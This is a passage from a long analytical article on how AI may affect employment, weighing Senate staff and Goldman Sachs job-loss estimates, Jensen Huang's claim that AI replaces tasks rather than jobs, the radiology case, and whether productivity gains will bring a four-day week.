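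Goldman Sachs also estimates how the economy would absorb displaced workers, which the staff do not. Briggs said that the American economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Displacing 15 million people over a decade means 1.5 million a year, so employers would have to create jobs only 5% faster to absorb them. Briggs therefore expects the unemployment rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year, provided the losses do not come all at once. To absorb the staff's figure of 9.7 million a year, employers would have to create jobs about a third faster.

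Goldman's method is more transparent and its result is more plausible for the next few years. But it cannot refute Hinton, because it assumes that AI will affect jobs as earlier technologies did, which he denies. Briggs said there would be no permanent job losses if history repeats itself.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, said on the same podcast that no general law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. The Senate staff had cited research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to show that automation eliminated more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016. But Acemoglu's own forecast is much lower than the staff's, a net job loss of less than 2% to 4% within five years, with larger losses possible later if companies keep investing mainly in replacing workers. A breakthrough in robotics could change that forecast, since physical tasks make up about half of work in the American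 economy.

### Critics and a missing reply

The most damaging criticism came within a day, when *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* (Pethokoukis, 2025) argued that the staff had treated the share of tasks that AI could do as the share of workers who would lose their jobs. James Pethokoukis, a policy writer who generally favors faster technological progress, admitted that the method was too vague for him to be sure. He also asked ChatGPT to judge the report and got a harsh answer, which is no better as evidence than the ratings he was criticizing.

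The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticized the report on broader grounds. According to its *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), the staff used an O*NET ranking of task complexity and assumed that AI would take the simplest tasks first. The staff described no such ranking, so this objection does not apply. ITIF's historical comparison is better. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. By the end of 2021, employment had grown by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, which ITIF names as the occupation they considered most at risk, and had fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, supposedly the safest. Two occupations are a weak test, and the period ended before ChatGPT existed, but the example shows that an occupation with a high automation score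 can still grow.

ITIF also accused the staff of the lump-of-labor fallacy, and the staff's total does leave out new jobs. But the staff argued elsewhere, as Hinton has, that AI might take the new jobs too, so a factory worker could not escape by learning to code. They did not include this argument for ignoring new jobs in their model or show when it would begin to apply.

In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the 100 million with ordinary turnover, calculating that Americans leave or lose 480 to 720 million jobs in a decade. But most of those people quit, and employers usually fill the position again. A fairer comparison is with job losses from downsizing or closures, which affect about 6% of workers each year, or around 10 million people, according to ITIF. The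 staff's 9.7 million a year would nearly double that. Rinehart's stronger objection was that the model included little about what automation costs employers or how they would reassign the remaining tasks.

Some criticism came from the left, including from Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he complained that Sanders had relied on a chatbot and was repeating the AI industry's own story about its products. He also described AI as too unreliable to replace many workers, an argument that AI's progress in 2026 has made look dated. His complaint about the source still holds, because a model can be very good at accounting without being especially good at predicting how many accountants employers will dismiss.

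Sanders's office does not appear to have answered any of these critics directly. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech on 25 February, Sanders (2026) called the report "well-researched" and repeated its percentages for truck drivers, accountants and fast food workers without mentioning that they came from ChatGPT. In September he used wording that is easier to defend, warning at Riverside Church in New York of the loss of "tens of millions of jobs", according to Puri (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'*.

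### Why work matters, and who owns the gains

Sanders's case rests only partly on the number. In the February speech, he said that work often "gives our lives meaning and purpose" and asked what would happen when millions of people lost "their source of connection to other human beings". Hinton had touched on this when he said that a basic income would not deal with dignity, but Sanders gave it more emphasis. The argument implies that replacing lost wages would solve only part of the problem.

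There is good evidence that losing a job hurts people more than the lost income can explain. But the evidence comes from societies in which most adults work, and being unemployed among people with jobs may be much worse than not working when few others do. Sanders also wants a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, so he does not treat all work as good.

Hinton blames the way society is organized for the harm that higher productivity may do, and Sanders also adds specific proposals for changing it, particularly who owns companies. The 2025 report recommended that large companies give workers at least 20% of their stock and 45% of the seats on their boards, and called for a "robot tax", an idea Gates has also supported. To show that workers had missed out on earlier gains, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff wrote that productivity had risen by 150% since 1973 while average weekly wages had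 fallen by nearly $30 after inflation. Weekly pay is a poor measure of this because the average workweek has also become about three hours shorter. ITIF countered that total wages had risen by 649% since 1982, but that figure cannot have been adjusted for inflation, since the whole economy grew only about threefold in real terms.

In June 2026 Sanders went further, proposing a sovereign wealth fund that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. His Senate office announced the bill in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would get its shares through a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026). In an opinion piece, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that this was justified because the companies had trained their models on other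 people's writing, art and research without paying for it.

A $7 trillion fund would replace only a small part of the lost wages. If it paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $280 billion, or about $820 for each American. Paying 97 million displaced workers the average salary of $81,000 would cost $7.9 trillion a year, more than the whole fund. Shares do have an advantage over a fixed payment. If AI replaced far more workers than expected, the companies would probably become more valuable and the fund would grow. But if competition passed most of the savings on to employers and their customers, the fund would gain little. Investors might also put less money into companies after the government had taken half of them.

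### The proposals for a pause

Sanders also wants to slow the technology down. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on AI data centers (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The reasons he gave for such a moratorium in his February speech included jobs, safety, electricity prices and the environment.

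By August his reasons had changed. In a letter on the 10th, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, arguing that they were losing control of their models and that AI might help people make biological weapons. The letter does not mention jobs. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes the legislation as "forthcoming" and says violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

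A pause would do less for workers in the short term than its supporters might hope. Employers could keep installing existing models, which Neil Thompson of MIT told Goldman Sachs takes much longer than improving them. A call center, for example, could still automate its inquiries during the pause. The pause would matter more for Hinton's claim that displaced workers will have no other jobs to go to, because that requires AI far more general than today's. Even a ban on superintelligence would not necessarily rule this out, because an AI that was only as capable as people, but cheaper, could still take their jobs.

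## Huang's claim that AI replaces tasks rather than jobs

The Senate staff inferred job losses almost directly from the tasks that AI could do, which Huang thinks is a mistake. "Some jobs will go away. Many jobs will be new and invented," he said on Fox Business on 28 August 2025, in the interview where he made the prediction reported in Fortune. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Will Actually Make Us Busier in the Future* reports that he was surest that "every job will be changed as a result of AI". He also thought a four-day week was probable, though he expected people to be busier.

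Huang's position has hardly changed since, but his language has become more combative. In April 2026 he predicted at Stanford that more people would be working at the end of the AI revolution than at its beginning (Burleigh, *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever*, 2026). In July he told the news site Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI could destroy half of American jobs (Axios, *Nvidia CEO*, 2026). A day or two later he said at Startup School, an event held by the investment firm Y Combinator, that "the narrative about AI destroying jobs is exactly backwards" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, 2026).

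In late August 2026, Huang returned to Fox Business and responded to a letter in which Gates had warned of massive unemployment. "Some jobs will be eliminated. Many new jobs will be created," he said (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create ‘hundreds of thousands’*). He had given nearly the same answer a year earlier.

These statements differ in strength. At Startup School, right after saying "exactly backwards", Huang said only that AI "doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs". That is true if even a few jobs survive the automation of their tasks, and Hinton could agree with it. The Stanford forecast, which is about the net number of jobs, contradicts Hinton directly. Huang's argument supports the weaker statement well, but the stronger one depends on an assumption about customers that he seldom states.

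### A job's purpose and its tasks

Huang gave his fullest explanation in a March 2026 interview with Lex Fridman. He said that the purpose of a job and the tasks and tools used to do it "are related, not the same" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). A radiologist's task is to study medical scans, and the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease. A software engineer's task is to write code, and the purpose is to solve problems. Huang said he had never cared how many lines of code his engineers wrote, and that Nvidia would employ more engineers in future.

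Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. An employer pays a worker to serve a purpose, and the tasks are only the means.
2. AI can take over many of the tasks, but some of what the purpose requires still needs a person.
3. With those tasks automated, each worker can serve the purpose faster and more cheaply.
4. Customers then want so much more of the service that the remaining human work keeps at least as many people busy as before.

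If all four hold, employment in the occupation stays level or grows.

The first two are a good reply to anyone who assumes that a job will disappear because its tasks can be automated. But they show only that some human work will remain, not how many people will do it. An insurer will want claims settled for as long as it sells insurance, but either ten clerks or two could serve that purpose.

One of Huang's own examples shows that a job can disappear even when its purpose survives. In a June 2026 interview, Fox News' *Jensen Huang* (2026), he recalled that washing machines had replaced the people who did laundry for a living. Everybody still wanted clean clothes, but customers could now wash their own. Huang added that a whole industry making household appliances had grown up instead. That is a fair point about new jobs elsewhere, and it is economists' usual answer to Hinton, but it does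 not help the laundry workers who were replaced.

The same difficulty applies to Huang's frequent statement that most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI, not to AI itself (Fortune, 2026). If one clerk with AI can do the work of two, and there are no extra claims to process, the second clerk is out of work whether the loss is attributed to the colleague or to the software.

Huang recognizes that demand matters. In July 2025 he said AI would not cause mass job losses unless "the world runs out of ideas" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Korean technology site Digital Today reports a more careful version, that the effect on a job depends on whether demand for its purpose can grow and whether human judgment stays central to it.

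### How much demand has to grow

Economists measure how customers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% price cut raises purchases by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and customers are not very responsive. If it raises purchases by 1.5%, the elasticity is 1.5.

Suppose a business has 100 workers, wages are its only cost, and AI removes 30% of the labor needed for each unit it sells. Competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, so the price also falls by 30%, to 0.7 of what it was. If the elasticity *e* stays the same all the way down, sales are multiplied by 0.7^−*e*. The number of workers is the labor per unit times the number of units:

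0.7 × 0.7^−*e* = 0.7^(1−*e*)

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Workers needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | 84 | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | 120 | +20% |

Employment stays the same at an elasticity of exactly 1 because customers buy more units at a lower price but spend the same total. All of that money goes to wages, so it still pays for 100 workers. The business hires if elasticity is above 1, because customers spend more in total, and cuts staff if it is below 1, because they spend less, even though the workers' purpose is the same in every row.

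The example favors Huang's claim, because most businesses have costs besides wages. If wages were only half of the cost, the same saving in labor would lower the price by just 15%. Sales would still have to rise by 43% to keep everyone employed, which would require an elasticity of about 2.2 (0.85^−2.2 ≈ 1.43). The business also has to pay for the AI, and it may keep part of the saving as profit. But demand can grow without a price cut, for example because the population is aging, and customers may value faster service at the same price.

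Elasticity affects employment more as AI improves. If AI removed 90% of the labor instead of 30%, employment would fall by 68% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple at 1.5.

Elasticity also usually changes over time. The economist James Bessen traced how American cotton mills hired more workers for much of the 19th century even as each yard of cloth took less labor, because people who owned very few clothes bought more as cloth got cheaper. Once they had enough, further labor-saving improvements reduced employment. An occupation can therefore fit Huang's account for decades and then stop fitting it.

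No one knows the elasticity of demand for most of the work that AI is beginning to do. Health care, the source of Huang's favorite example, is probably near the high end, as Hinton's exception for doctors implies. Insurance claims processing is probably near the low end, since cheaper processing does not lead to more car accidents.

### What happened to the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, according to The New Republic, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls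 that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected, and that the argument seemed compelling to him at the time.

Ten years later there are more radiologists, but how many more is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez sets Huang's remarks at Startup School beside a study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology, which found growth of about 12% between 2010 and 2022. Half of that period came before Hinton spoke, and it ended just as ChatGPT appeared. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer of the University of Virginia puts growth at about 10% for the decade to 2026, without naming a dataset. Huang's figure is about 20%, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. Herpfer's estimate would mean that the profession grew roughly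 as fast as American employment as a whole, which is modest but very far from what Hinton expected.

More recent figures also suggest a shortage of radiologists:

- Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.
- Average pay in 2025 was $571,000, up 9% in a year, according to the medical site Medscape.
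- In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

Mousa, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses a different survey, which put radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same decade, so radiologists' purchasing power grew by about 9%.

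Hinton has conceded part of the point. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. Gans similarly separates Hinton's prediction about the technology, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which also depended on hospitals, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's work. This is a little generous to Hinton, who had also said there were "plenty of radiologists already", a claim about how many the country would need.

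Huang uses the radiology episode to argue against alarming forecasts in general. When the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein asked him in September 2026 about Hinton's warnings, he cited the advice on radiologists as one that had proved wrong (Dina, *'Don't ship the product'*, 2026). He also argued that alarm is itself harmful because it may scare young people away from college (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). This concern has some support, since the doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Training a radiologist takes many years, so bad advice in 2016 could still be leaving patients without appointments today.

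### How far the radiology example goes

Huang argues that AI lets doctors study scans faster, so hospitals admit more patients and need more radiologists. Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is good evidence for that mechanism. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Waiting times for results roughly halved in the departments she describes. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and no radiologists were laid off.

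A 60% increase would more than offset a 27% gain in productivity, but not a 98% gain. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries. Still, it suggests that demand for scans can grow about as fast as productivity, as Huang's claim requires.

The evidence is weaker for AI, mainly because AI has not yet taken over the task. Huang told Fridman that computer vision became superhuman around 2019 or 2020 and that AI now drives every radiology platform. But most of the models Mousa describes look for a single finding in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital where they were not trained. By one 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. If she is right, radiologists have kept their jobs partly because AI does not yet do most of their reading, so their continued employment is not evidence of what will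 happen when it does.

Mousa was writing in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. But legal and financial barriers would protect radiologists' jobs even if AI read scans very well. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software made alone, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks these barriers are now much of the reason radiologists haven't been replaced. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he says in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article that disagrees with him. One reason to disagree is that a system can be more accurate than a skilled radiologist on average and still make some mistakes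 that a person would not (Knowable Magazine).

The shortage of radiologists is also ambiguous evidence for Huang's claim. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce, but also because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. Employers may be struggling to fill positions because too few doctors are trained, as well as because demand is growing. If Hinton's advice discouraged people from entering the profession, it helped create the high salaries that now count as evidence against him.

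Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine that is "well and truly alive". Gans argues that job losses among radiologists could have had other causes, but their survival shows that other workers are safe from AI too. The inference would be sound if radiologists had been exposed to AI, but rules on payment and insurance have kept most of it out of their work. Few other office workers have similar protection; no law requires a licensed human to sign off on an advertisement or a spreadsheet, for example.

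The radiology case refutes one common way of forecasting. Hinton took a technical prediction about a single task, which looked reasonable, and drew a conclusion about a whole profession that turned out badly wrong. Anyone who repeats that step for another occupation, as the Senate staff did for several hundred, ought to explain why it will work better this time. But the radiology case is not evidence of how elastic demand is for accounting or customer service, or of what will happen to total employment.

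### Software engineers, data centers and Nvidia's interests

Huang's second example is software, where licensing doesn't protect jobs. In June 2026 he argued that if the world's developers earn $3 trillion and can now produce $9 trillion of work, any sensible employer would want more of them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA’s CEO Says the Jobs Doomsayers Have It Backwards* (2026) reports that he based the threefold gain on data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Code changes there had tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the number of developers stayed about the same.

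Huang reaches $9 trillion by assuming that customers will buy three times as much software at the old price, which is what he has to prove. If the price fell by two-thirds and customers bought three times as much, the total would still be $3 trillion and employers would need no more developers than before. That is an elasticity of 1, and it fits his own data, in which output tripled and the number of developers did not grow. If code changes are a fair measure of output, his figures are evidence against a collapse in programming jobs up to 2026, but not evidence of growth. That measure is doubtful now that AI can produce code changes so easily.

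Huang also told Fridman that the number of people who can code had gone from 30 million to perhaps a billion, because anybody can now describe a program to an AI system. A carpenter who does this gains a useful tool but is still a carpenter, and if he no longer pays a programmer to build his website, the programmer loses a customer.

Huang also said in late August 2026 that new chip plants and data centers were creating "hundreds of thousands of jobs". Hiring for this work is booming. QTS, a data center company, had about 10,000 workers on its sites in mid-2025 and expected 40,000 by the end of 2026, according to Fore. But many construction jobs are temporary, as Axios points out, and a finished data center needs far fewer people than its construction did. Even half a million jobs would be only a thirtieth of the 15 million workers that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over ten years.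 These jobs also have no bearing on whether the purpose of a clerk's or radiologist's job protects it from AI.

Some of Huang's other numbers are unreliable. The Next Web reports that he claimed manufacturing jobs had grown by about 50% in recent years, but Axios notes that manufacturing employment is still below its peak after the pandemic.

Nvidia has an obvious stake in whether the public expects AI to create jobs. In early August 2026 it committed up to $105 billion to support a single data center in Ohio for OpenAI. People who expect AI to create jobs are less likely to oppose such projects or to vote for candidates who would tax them. Nvidia's stake is a good reason to check Huang's figures, and it probably explains why he talks about radiologists much more than translators.

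Huang's commercial interest in AI is not a reason to reject his argument, whose premises are true or false whoever states them. Commercial interest can produce either optimistic or pessimistic predictions about jobs, and it is not clear that optimism would sell the most chips. Nvidia earns the same from a company that uses AI to replace its clerks as from one that uses AI to help them, and Hinton believes that investors are counting on replacement. Amodei also sells AI, and his forecast for entry-level jobs was bleak, though he has since softened it.

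### When the job is the task

Huang acknowledges that some workers are at risk. "If your job is just to chop vegetables, Cuisinart's gonna replace you," he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025, referring to a brand of food processor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Nvidia’s CEO says AI adoption will be gradual*, 2026). He told Fridman that disruption was very probable "if your job is the task". In July 2026 he accepted that call center work was "very likely to be highly automated", though he thought the judgment around it would stay human.

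The arithmetic supports him here. If AI removes a share *s* of the labor in each unit of a service, demand has to grow to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level to keep everyone employed. A study of hospital radiologists in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that, and the rest of the work took as long as before, hospitals would need 56% more cases to keep the same number of radiologists. For customer service representatives, the Senate staff's figure of 83% means that inquiries would have to grow to almost six times their old level. At 95%, demand would have to grow to twenty times its old level, and at 100% no increase would be enough, because the service would need no human labor.

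Huang's distinction offers almost no protection for jobs made up mostly of one automatable task. Those jobs are hard to identify, because anyone can describe a job's purpose broadly enough to outlast the task. For example, someone who chops vegetables helps to feed hungry people, and a call center worker solves customers' problems. A better test is to list the work that would remain after AI took over the task and ask whether anyone would pay a person to do it. A hospital radiologist would still have a long list, including advising other doctors, supervising examinations and performing procedures. A call center worker might have little left besides dealing with angry customers and unusual cases.

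Job titles are a poor guide to whether AI will replace a whole job or only some of its tasks. Jeff Chang, who later founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, spent ten years reading 150 to 200 studies on every night shift. His job was much closer to a single task than that of a fellow radiologist who sees patients, although the same licensing rules protected both.

Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a website's rules, shows how far automation can go where tasks are narrow and no license is needed. Machines make 94% of these decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. Nearly all of the growth in this work has therefore gone to machines, though the percentages do not measure lost jobs, since the companies could never have paid people to check so much material.

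Huang's argument is least complete for the many jobs that lie between the radiologist's and the vegetable chopper's. Suppose AI can do half the work of ten clerks. Each clerk's job still has a purpose and plenty of remaining tasks, but if demand does not grow, the employer can give those tasks to five of the clerks and dismiss the rest. Huang's advice to learn to use AI will help a clerk be among the five who stay, but it cannot help all ten keep their jobs.

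Herpfer, who thinks radiology holds a lesson for most occupations, says jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI does not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Huang told Fridman in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI", but he was using a loose definition that only requires AI to build a billion-dollar company, even if the company soon fails. In September he predicted that AGI as people commonly understand it could arrive within a few years, according to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026).

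His second premise, that some of the work still needs a person, is then in doubt. When Rogan asked whether robots might one day do one of the new jobs Huang had imagined, making clothes for other robots, Huang answered, "Eventually. And then there'll be something else." He did not address Hinton's objection that machines could do the something else as well. His other reply, in September, was that companies would still have to give AI systems their purpose and context. That will probably be true for some time, but setting a purpose takes far fewer people than carrying it out.

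## Whether higher productivity brings a four-day week

Liz Claman raised the four-day week when she interviewed Huang on Fox Business on 28 August 2025, asking whether "every country" would adopt one because AI had made people so much more productive. According to Gizmodo, Huang first answered that he was afraid "we are going to be busier in the future than now". He said he always has more ideas than he can pursue, so faster work lets him start on more of them, and he thinks most companies and countries are the same.

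He then said he expected economic output and productivity to grow and people to have "more things to do". He added that it was "probably the case" that "we have four-day work weeks", with more time for family, reading and travel. He said he was "hopeful for that day too" but gave no date.

News outlets reported the remark with different degrees of confidence. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says he's in talks with Trump admin*, Huang said that higher productivity "could eventually" lead to four-day weeks. Fortune's headline the next day was *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will 'probably' bring 4-day work weeks*, though the article also warned that life would not slow down (Lichtenberg, 2025).

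The two halves of Huang's answer are compatible if by "busier" he meant that people will get more done in each hour, since they could then be busier from Monday to Thursday and still have Friday off. His later remarks support this reading. At Stanford in April 2026, Burleigh reports, he described AI agents "harassing you, micromanaging you", which is a complaint about the pace of work more than its length. If he meant longer hours, a four-day week would be possible only if each of the four days were longer.

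But his reason for expecting people to be busier is also a reason to doubt the shorter week. A company with more ideas than it can pursue will want to use any hours AI saves to work on the next one. His only support for the four-day week was historical. "We came from a world of seven-day work weeks," he said, and people now work five days.

### How hours, jobs and output are linked

A single identity connects Huang's shorter week to Hinton's unemployment:

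total hours = workers × hours per worker = output ÷ productivity

Productivity is output per hour worked, so when it rises, the same output takes fewer hours. If 160 million people each work 40 hours a week, they work 6.4 billion hours in total. If AI then raises productivity by 25%, producing the same output takes 6.4 ÷ 1.25 = 5.12 billion hours, a fifth fewer.

| What happens | Total hours a week | Hours per worker | Workers |
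|---|---|---|---|
| Same output, everyone works less | 5.12 billion | 32 | 160 million |
| Same output, same working week | 5.12 billion | 40 | 128 million |
| Same output, some of each | 5.12 billion | 36 | 142 million |
| Output rises 25% | 6.4 billion | 40 | 160 million |

The same technical improvement can therefore lead to a four-day week for all, 32 million people without work, or no change in hours or jobs.

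Huang's expectations are consistent with the identity as long as productivity grows faster than output. If productivity rose by 50% and everyone moved to 32 hours, output would still rise by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) without any layoffs. If companies had enough new ideas to raise output by 50% as well, they would need as many hours of work as before.

The economist Alex Tabarrok used the same arithmetic in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026). He wrote that a 40% unemployment rate and a three-day week both cut total hours by 40%, though the first sounds like a catastrophe and the second sounds wonderful. He concluded that the difference "boils down to distribution", and that governments have more control over how work is distributed than over AI's effect on the amount of work.

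Tabarrok called the two outcomes the same only "to a first approximation", and the approximation is poor if AI helps some occupations much more than others. Suppose half of the 160 million workers have office jobs, and the whole saving of 1.28 billion hours comes from those jobs. Offices would then need 1.92 billion hours a week, or 60 million people working 32 hours each. The other 80 million workers, including nurses and electricians, would be no more productive than before, so on a 32-hour week it would take 100 million people to do their work. About 20 million office workers would have to change occupation, or hospitals could be short of staff while offices had too many.

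### Who gets the time that AI saves

If customers buy enough extra output, productivity gains free up no working hours, as in the last row of the table. If they do not, whether the freed hours lead to a four-day week depends mainly on pay, and on whether workers or the law can influence the employer's choice.

In the insurance office, the manager could handle the usual claims with ten clerks working 32 hours a week or eight working 40. Keeping all ten on their old weekly pay would leave the wage bill unchanged, while keeping eight would cut it by a fifth. A 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay raises hourly pay by 25%, so the clerks would get the entire productivity gain and the insurer would have nothing left over to pay for the AI. If the manager cut weekly pay in line with hours, each clerk would lose a fifth of her income. Some costs, such as training and American health insurance, depend on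 the number of employees and not on their hours, which is another reason to prefer eight clerks to ten.

Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, doesn't expect a shorter week soon, because employers and workers are both short of money. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Everyone is focused on productivity, so no time soon." Dan Schawbel, who has studied four-day weeks for seven years, agrees and argues that under American capitalism, productivity gains go toward more output.

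In 2018, Schawbel led a survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries. If pay stayed the same, 34% said they would choose a four-day week, and 28% chose five days. But employees can rarely choose their hours, because a job usually comes with a fixed schedule. Behavioral Scientist's *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?* points out that this is not the free "market in hours" that the standard economic model assumes.

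### Working hours since the nineteenth century

Huang's historical premise is roughly right over the long run. Using data compiled by Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, Tabarrok calculated that the average American worker's hours fell by 40%, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment. He told Fortune that work took up about 30% of a person's life in 1870 and takes up about 10% now, because childhood and retirement have grown longer (Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). Future gains could likewise go into earlier retirement or more holidays and leave the five-day week unchanged.

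The claim that "every industrial revolution" shortens the week is weaker. Huang said only that each one leads to "some change in social behavior", but he said it to support the idea of a four-day week. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated that people in Britain, where the first industrial revolution began, worked longer hours in 1830 than in 1760. The seven-day week that Huang mentioned was unusual, since most nineteenth-century factory workers had Sundays off.

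A bigger problem for his premise is that American hours fell quickly before the Second World War but have fallen slowly since. The economist Robert Whaples traced the decline from 70 hours a week or more to the 40-hour standard that followed the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 (Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024)). Schawbel gives an average of 38 hours in 1950 and 34 now. Part of that decline reflects part-time work. The economics site Econlib, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the 2024 average at 34.2 hours for all workers but 42 for those with full-time jobs.

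Over the same period American productivity more than quadrupled, equal to about six gains of 25% in a row (1.25^6 ≈ 3.8). Any one of these gains could have allowed a four-day week without lowering output, but the average week shortened by only about half a day in total. If Americans had taken the whole gain as free time, they could now have a 1950 standard of living for less than ten hours' work a week. Instead, they mostly consumed more, including bigger houses and much more medical care.

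John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1930, when people worked about 47 hours a week. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards would be four to eight times as high and people would need to work only 15 hours a week. His forecast for living standards has turned out about right for Britain and the United States, but the 15-hour week has no prospect of arriving by 2030. According to Econlib, people still need to work because time and other resources remain scarce despite automation. Once machines take over the most valuable activities, people move on to the next most valuable ones. This is very close to Huang's remark about always having more ideas, and it explains why he may be right that people will be busier but wrong about a four-day week.

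Unions and legislation account for some of the decline in hours, though it is hard to say how much. American unions campaigned for an eight-hour day from the 1860s. Henry Ford gave his factory workers a five-day week in 1926, though no law required it. The 1938 act made employers pay time and a half beyond a weekly limit, which fell to 40 hours in 1940. Since average weekly hours had already fallen to about 47 by Keynes's day, the act can't have caused most of the decline. It extended and fixed in law a standard that rising wages, unions and some employers had already made achievable.

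The comparison with Europe is stronger evidence that institutions matter. Western Europeans and Americans worked similar hours until the early 1970s, but Europeans have since worked much less, despite having the same technology. Economists cited in Behavioral Scientist attribute the gap to unions and mandatory holidays. They doubt that culture explains it, because they see no reason for the two cultures to have begun diverging so sharply then.

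### What the trials found

Companies that have tried shorter weeks have mostly liked them. In the usual model, called 100–80–100, employees get 100% of their pay for 80% of their hours and promise 100% of their previous output. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this from part-time work, which lowers pay in proportion, and from compressed hours, which fit the same 40 hours into fewer days. Of the three, only the 100–80–100 model turns higher productivity into free time for workers.

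The table includes Iceland's experiment, which shortened the week without removing a day. Details of the experiment come from *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of research.

| Trial | Participants | Change | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2015–2020 | About 2,500 public employees | From 40 hours to 35 or 36 | 354 employees |
| Microsoft Japan, August 2019 | About 2,300 employees | Fridays off for one month | None |
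| 4 Day Week Global, 2022 | Over 900 employees at 33 firms | Four days for six months | None |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | About 2,900 employees at 61 firms | Four days for six months | None |
| Six English-speaking countries, published 2025 | 2,896 employees at 141 organizations | Four days for six months | 285 employees at 12 firms |

In the British trial, 71% of employees reported less burnout and the firms' revenue hardly changed (James, 2026, *When 61 UK companies cut the working week to four days*). All but five of the firms kept the shorter week. None of the 33 firms in the earlier trial planned to return to five days, and 13% of their employees said no amount of money would persuade them to. Those firms also reported 38% more revenue than in the same months a year earlier. This is not evidence that the shorter week raised revenue, since the firms may have been growing anyway and the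 pandemic was still affecting the previous year.

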